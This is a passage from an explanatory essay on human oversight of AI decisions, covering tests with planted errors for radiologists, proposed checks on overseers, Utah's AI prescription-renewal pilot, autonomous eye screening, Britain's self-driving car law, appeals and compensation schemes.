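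The hospital also needs to test radiologists with cases where the software is right. Otherwise, a radiologist who rejected every result would get a perfect score.

With both kinds of test, the override rate becomes informative. Suppose the radiologists override 20 results in 1,000 real cases, catch 75 per cent of errors and never overturn a correct result. The software must then have made about 27 errors, of which seven got through. In general, if *r* is the override rate and *c* is the share of errors caught, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

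*r* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

The confidence interval for *c* gives a range of three to 11 missed errors per 1,000 cases. If the radiologists do sometimes overturn correct results, some of the 20 overrides were mistakes, and the estimate has to allow for them.

These estimates are reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which is often doubtful. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual flaws or an implausible scene. An officer may then learn to spot the fakes. Airports know what a gun looks like, but a hospital can plant only the kinds of error it already knows its software makes.

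Whether reviewers correct a mistake also depends on who they think made it. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed that an AI had given it rather than a person. A hospital that presented planted errors as a colleague's work could therefore overestimate how well radiologists check the software.

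To test whether reviewers notice discrimination, an auditor would have to alter a whole batch of recommendations, since a single planted file is not enough. For example, she could alter loan recommendations so that they refuse women more often than men with the same income. The test works only if reviewers normally see enough cases together to compare them.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more attentive, because reviewers then find something from time to time. If so, a hospital that plants errors for only one week will measure its radiologists when they are most alert. Planting errors throughout the year would give a more realistic result.

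### Is it right to plant errors among real cases?

An airport passenger loses a few seconds when an officer reacts to a bomb that isn't in her bag. The risk would be much greater if a hospital changed the software's result for a real patient. A radiologist might accept the false result, and a woman with a tumour could receive a letter saying she was healthy. The hospital could plan to restore the correct result before sending the letter, but its computer system might fail to do so.

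The hospital can largely avoid this risk by attaching old scans with known outcomes to fictitious patient records and blocking any report from leaving the department. In its checklist, EDPS recommends planting errors only where they don't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. For emergency care, that probably means running the test as a separate exercise, since reviewing fictitious cases could delay care for real patients.

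Even a safe test takes radiologists' time away from real patients. Sixty scans at five minutes each take five hours. That seems reasonable if the hospital acts on the results, but not if it only wants a number for its annual report.

Planting errors also deceives the reviewers, which is much easier to defend if the hospital tells them in advance that it does this, without saying which cases are tests, and explains how it will use the results. If it dismisses reviewers for missing a few planted errors, the rest will start to flag anything doubtful. It may also dismiss the wrong people, because the difference between a radiologist who catches 45 out of 60 planted errors and one who catches 40 could easily be chance. A poor result is a reason to look first at caseloads, screens and training, which affect everyone in the department.

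### Checks on the overseers

Someone also has to check the organisation that runs these tests, because it benefits from a good result. Laux takes his approach from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions are built on distrust. Elections and courts protect citizens if officials turn out to be incompetent or corrupt. Laux applies this to AI with six principles, mainly for public bodies:

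- *Justification*: an organisation explains in writing why it uses the AI and provides evidence that its overseers are competent, as Green's institutional oversight also requires.
- *Periodical mandates*: auditors rotate, so that they have less reason to please a client in the hope of more work.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide together, in case one of them has bad motives.
- *Limited competence*: no oversight body has unlimited powers, and others with similar expertise can check it.
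- *Justiciability and accountability*: people can appeal, and can take those responsible to court.
- *Transparency*: the organisation discloses whether the human involvement is real, whether the overseers themselves rely on AI and how they performed in tests.

Laux admits that the principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture, but she may leave just after learning how the software fails. He expects the principles to be better at correcting bad incentives than at making overseers more competent. His proposal is an argument from political theory and has not been tested. The EDPS endorses the general idea but warns that it might not work in an organisation whose own norms are biased, because the additional people may share the same prejudice.

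A regulator can check whether an organisation's oversight is effective by using a checklist or testing the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains the difficulties with both. A checklist takes little work, but having a stop button and a training course doesn't prove that anyone catches errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says its own checklist is for self-assessment and isn't a formal test of compliance.

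Testing overseers gives better evidence but requires time and people who know how to run experiments. The results may not apply to another hospital with different staff, and they may go out of date when the provider updates the software. Some of the law's aims are also hard to turn into a test. An auditor can count missed tumours, but people disagree about what makes a set of loan decisions fair.

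Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing overseers when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it did its best. To prevent this, a regulator could make the organisation commit to a pass mark before the test.

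Suppose a hospital promises that its radiologists will catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors, and they catch 45 out of 60. That is only 75 per cent, but the confidence interval includes 80 per cent, so the hospital could say it was unlucky. The regulator should decide in advance how many errors to plant and what to do if the result is unclear, such as run a second test with more cases. It should also have an outsider choose the cases and dates, so that the hospital can't put its best radiologists on duty for the test.

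### What an affected person could ask to see

A woman who has had a mammogram or a man refused a loan can't audit the software. But each could reasonably ask the organisation a few questions about the decision:

- Did AI contribute to it, and did the reviewer see the AI's answer before forming her own view?
- What did she look at besides the AI's answer, and what qualified her to judge it?
- Who will reconsider the decision if there is information that she didn't have?

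The organisation could answer other questions once for everybody, by publishing the figures:

- How long do reviewers spend on a case, with refusals or negative results shown separately?
- Can they refuse the AI's recommendation without a penalty, and do they have targets for agreeing with it?
- How many planted errors did they catch, out of how many, and how many correct results did they overturn?
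- Who ran the test, and has the software changed since?

The organisation can fairly keep some things private. Publishing the planted cases would ruin the next test. A bank may also have good reason not to give an angry applicant a clerk's name, though it can still describe the clerk's role and training. Most people won't study these figures, but a journalist, a patients' group or a lawyer can do so for them.

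A hospital may worry that patients will be alarmed to read that its radiologists missed 15 of 60 planted errors. It could look worse than a hospital that has never tested anyone and only promises that a doctor checks every scan. Laux wants the technical standards under the AI Act to require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform. If every hospital had to publish its results, testing radiologists honestly would no longer put a hospital at a disadvantage.

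## Can AI be acceptable when no professional signs off each decision?

Some AI services already make decisions about individuals without a professional approving each one. Patients and passengers who use them rely on other protections, such as a company that accepts liability, an insurer that pays, a regulator that can stop the service, or a person who will reconsider a case on request.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

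Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices symptoms. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. An assistant in an ordinary doctor's practice photographs the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, the practice refers her to an eye specialist. Otherwise, she comes back for another screening in a year.

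In a trial with about 900 patients before the authorisation, the software detected roughly 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. At that rate, it would wrongly clear about 13 of every 100 patients with more than mild disease, and no doctor would have looked at their photographs.

Many patients, however, never get to a specialist. In the ACCESS trial, published in 2024, researchers offered some young people with diabetes the AI test during an ordinary clinic visit and referred the others to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of the second. At these rates, even eye doctors who never missed anything would find the disease in only about 22 of every 100 affected people, while the software would find it in about 87. This comparison is rough because it combines two trials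 with patients of different ages. In ACCESS, about a third of those whom the software referred after a bad result didn't go on to see an eye doctor.

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's performance when practices use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. The patient's doctor is still responsible for referring and treating her. The American Medical Association has supported this division since 2019, holding that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it. But the company's commitment doesn't clearly cover a patient whose case is among the 13 in 100 that the software was expected to miss.

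Patients seem comfortable with such tests. In a small Australian study of similar software, 96 per cent of 96 patients were satisfied, and 78 per cent of those who answered a later survey preferred it to the usual method. Eye screening is also an unusually favourable case, because the software answers one narrow question, researchers can check its answers against experts' answers, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for the next year's test to catch some missed cases.

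### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription takes broader judgement than reading a photograph. In January 2026, Utah began letting software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

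The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out how the software renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health, then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or refers her to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list of drugs it could renew originally had 192 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

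Physicians' involvement shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Which renewals a physician reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | All of them, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | All of them, for the next 1,000 patients | After the software has sent it |
| Three | 5 to 10 per cent | Monthly |

Only phase one has a human in the loop. In phase two, a physician who spots a mistake may still be able to warn the patient, but in phase three no physician looks at most renewals. The software must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can request one at any time. The pharmacist can do this because each renewal is marked as coming from AI.

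The agreement leaves an injured patient free to sue Doctronic. The company also has malpractice insurance covering the AI, and according to Fortune (2026), this is meant to hold the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor. The insurance makes it easier for a patient to find a defendant who can pay, but she still has to prove her case.

A doctor's name may also appear on renewals she never considered. The state promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the "named prescriber" if she relies on the software and has no direct contact with the patient. This protects her licence from mistakes she had no chance to prevent. But it also means that the name on a prescription may not reflect any human judgement, as happens with nominal approval. Patients are less likely to be misled than the woman with the mammogram, because Doctronic must tell them they are dealing with AI.

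### What doctors objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, it called for its immediate suspension, arguing that every refill is a chance to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that the software already had to make the same checks, and that the pilot was safe because a physician was reviewing every refill. The physician's review is a good defence of phase one, but it can't justify moving to phase three, when that review ends. The officials also complained that the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting. The board then ratified the letter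 unanimously, according to minutes published by the State of Utah.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. Mello (2026) was more favourable in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, calling the early physician review and automatic referrals meaningful safeguards. Both can be right, because reviewing a sample of renewals, like any later audit, protects future patients more than it protects a patient whose own renewal nobody checked.

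The board also somewhat idealises refills. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The software's questions may be an improvement if her usual doctor would have clicked "renew" without looking at her record, but perhaps not if the doctor would have noticed that her blood pressure had fallen and reduced the dose.

### Five months of results

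Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of requests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, she wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

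For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals. The first physician accepted about 655 of these and questioned the other 65. The second accepted about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither physician had approved.

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the software's favour because a second physician looked only at disagreements, so her opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have given her a sample of the renewals that the first physician had accepted. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the software's recommendation may have influenced them if they saw it first.

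Even so, Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement is lower than the 99.2 per cent it had advertised, although the advertised figure came from a company study of a different task, treatment plans in urgent care. Legion, which has a similar pilot in Utah, must exceed 98 per cent agreement to leave its first phase and 99 per cent to leave its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's result would fall well short of both thresholds if the state measured agreement in the same way.

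Physicians also thought the software had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but they would then be using a less cautious version than the one physicians had tested.

In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits. The absence of incidents is encouraging but weak evidence, because the numbers are small. If a fraction *p* of renewals causes serious harm, the chance of seeing no such harm in *n* independent renewals is

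(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1.2 per cent of renewals caused harm, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 250 renewals. So 250 renewals without harm would rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, only harm rates above about 1.2 per cent. The drug list covers nine classes of medicine, so if patients were spread evenly, each class would have only about 28 renewals. Press reports describe a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 renewals in *each* class. That would give much better evidence about blood thinners, for example.

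Random sampling in phase three would be slow to detect rare harms. Suppose the software sends out 2,000 renewals a month and two of them are dangerous. A 10 per cent sample would include a dangerous one about once every five months, by which time patients would have received ten of them.

### What Utah changed

After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists outside checks on Doctronic's data, new terms to clarify liability and the removal of one drug. By November, two drugs had been removed, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office had also considered making the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list improved requirements on records. These requirements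 address part of the board's complaint, because software that relies on a patient's own account misses anything she has forgotten.

In October, Utah approved three more health pilots, this time with outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One of them, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its software prescribes acne creams to new patients. A physician reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, weekly for the next 400, and then at least 10 per cent of them each month. Nolla met the licensing board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

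The public's opinion is harder to judge. Doctronic says repeat use is "off the charts", but people who chose an AI service and came back to it aren't typical patients. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's overview, finds that American states will let AI deliver some care but still expect licensed humans to be accountable for it. Utah hasn't yet shown what that accountability would mean in Doctronic's third phase for a case no human reviewed.

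### A car without a responsible driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She must stay fit to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her to take control, her protection ends once she has had time to respond.

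An authorised company answers for how the car drives. It must show that the car can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can fine the company, order it to correct problems or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also bans marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it can't.

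This reverses the arrangement in Tempe, where Uber relied on its safety driver to catch the software's failures, and only she faced criminal charges. The Act wouldn't have protected her, because Uber's test car still needed someone to watch it. A company that wants to free its customers from blame has to build a car that doesn't need their attention.

Compensation is handled separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays people the car injures, without their having to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't need to hire a software expert to prove fault, though the insurer might.

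The government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works. American cities have more experience with driverless cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless taxi company Waymo found that Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo employees helped write the study, and the distance was too short to compare deaths, since American drivers average little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

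Authorities can also hold a company accountable when its cars have no driver. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The taxi had no driver to blame, so the investigation concentrated on Cruise. California suspended the company's permits, partly because regulators thought it had misled them about the crash. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

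Most people still say they don't want to ride in self-driving cars. In an American Automobile Association survey published in early 2025, 13 per cent of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle and 61 per cent were afraid of one. Surveys by the market research company J.D. Power have found far higher confidence among robotaxi passengers than among the general public. In San Francisco, where residents see the cars every day, polls by the campaign group GrowSF found that support rose from less than half in 2023 to about two-thirds in July 2025.

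Part of the gap between riders and others must come from selection, because people who are frightened of robotaxis don't order them. This is less of a problem for the San Francisco polls, which included people who had never ridden in one, though the group that ran them favours the technology. A passenger who takes 50 uneventful trips also learns that the car brakes smoothly and finds her address, but almost nothing about rare dangers such as fatal crashes, so her acceptance is a poor substitute for crash data.

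### Review on request

An organisation can also let software decide and have a person reconsider a case when someone objects. The UK now requires such reviews for many automated decisions. They bring in information the software lacked and concentrate staff time on disputed cases. A reviewer who sees only appeals also can't overturn correct decisions that nobody disputes.

The main weakness of relying on appeals is that people have to make them. According to KFF, a health research organisation, patients and their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals of advance approval in 2023, and the insurers at least partly reversed about 82 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, that is 120 appeals and 98 reversals. The 880 refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder on average. But if even a third of them should have been reversed,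 about 290 patients lost out, about three times as many as the appeals helped.

Suppose that 20 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 18 per cent of the mistakes. A reviewer who checked every refusal and caught only 30 per cent of the mistakes would correct more, although she would take much longer. Making appeals fairer would help more of the wrongly refused people who appeal, but even a perfect appeal panel would leave 80 per cent of the mistakes in place, because those people never appealed.

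People often don't appeal because they don't know they can, don't understand the decision, or are too ill or busy. Research on administrative burdens, notably by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, finds that forms, rules and stress are hardest on people with the least money, education or health. Appeals can therefore make a system unfair even if the software treats groups equally. For example, if software wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 appeal successfully in the first group but only 10 in the second, 60 mistakes remain in the first and 90 in the second.

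In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises debates about oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI and neglecting whether the person subject to its decision can understand, question and reshape it. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it to mean knowingly facing a major choice that is hard to reverse. Someone who "drifts" ends up on a path through inertia or circumstance. When a person follows a recommendation or fails to appeal, organisations can easily mistake this for consent, even though she may only have drifted into the result.

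Ji writes mainly about decisions that shape a life, such as choosing a career, and offers no data on appeals. But the argument also applies to the man who was refused a bank loan. If he needed the money to train as an electrician, he may give up the idea and tell himself it was never realistic. Winning an appeal a year later might get him the loan but not the place on the course. Ji thinks institutions should keep records of the assumptions behind such decisions, let people revisit them, and help people return to opportunities the decisions closed off. Disadvantaged people need this most because they have the least room to recover from a mistake.

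An organisation can reduce its dependence on appeals by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. When an appeal reveals a fault, the organisation can find other people affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to complain. It can also let people appeal with a single reply to the message announcing the decision. All three measures require a reviewer who is willing to disagree with the software.

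Appeals can't help with mistakes that look like good news. The woman with the missed tumour has no reason to contest a letter saying she is healthy, and a patient whose renewed medicine is slowly harming her kidneys may feel fine. These errors need checks that don't depend on a complaint, such as repeat screening, blood tests or comparing results with what later happened to patients. Appeals could therefore replace prior approval more safely for loans than for cancer screening.

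### Paying for harm without a signature

People injured by an AI decision still need someone to compensate them when no professional signed off on it. The three main ways to arrange this are strict company liability, compulsory insurance and no-fault compensation, and a country can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the injured person must show | Who pays | What encourages safer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
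| Strict company liability | That the product was defective or, under a stricter rule, that it caused the harm | The company | The company bears the cost of its errors, if it can afford to |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the liability rule requires | The insurer, which may recover the money from the party at fault | Premiums that rise with the company's claims |
| No-fault compensation | That the injury falls within the scheme | A fund paid for by levies or taxes | Levies that vary with safety, or separate regulation |

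The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, but only for defective products. Compulsory insurance covers claims that strict liability alone could leave unpaid, because a start-up with little capital can accept unlimited liability on paper and go bankrupt after one large claim.

These arrangements can also give the company that controls the software a reason to make it safer. Suppose a system causes £400,000 of harm once in every 20,000 cases, or £20 per case on average. A company that pays for all of that harm has a reason to spend up to £20 per case on preventing it. If only one injured person in four makes a claim, the company pays £5 per case and has a reason to spend only up to that amount. A flat levy of £20 per case would compensate everyone but give the company no reason to improve, because it would pay the same however safe its software was.

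New Zealand has the best-known no-fault scheme. Since the 1970s, it has compensated people for accidental injuries without requiring proof of fault, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The scheme also covers many injuries from medical treatment, but only if a registered health professional gives or directs the treatment. Injuries caused by a fully autonomous AI service might therefore not be covered unless parliament changed the definition of covered treatment.

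Compensation doesn't give the injured person an explanation of what happened. In New Zealand, a separate Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints and can recommend an apology or a change in practice. A similar body could ask a hospital why it let software clear mammograms by itself, and the software provider what it knew about dense breast tissue. A radiologist could also check the woman's old images and tell her whether the tumour was already visible. But because no person judged her scan at the time, nobody could give her a person's reasons for clearing it.
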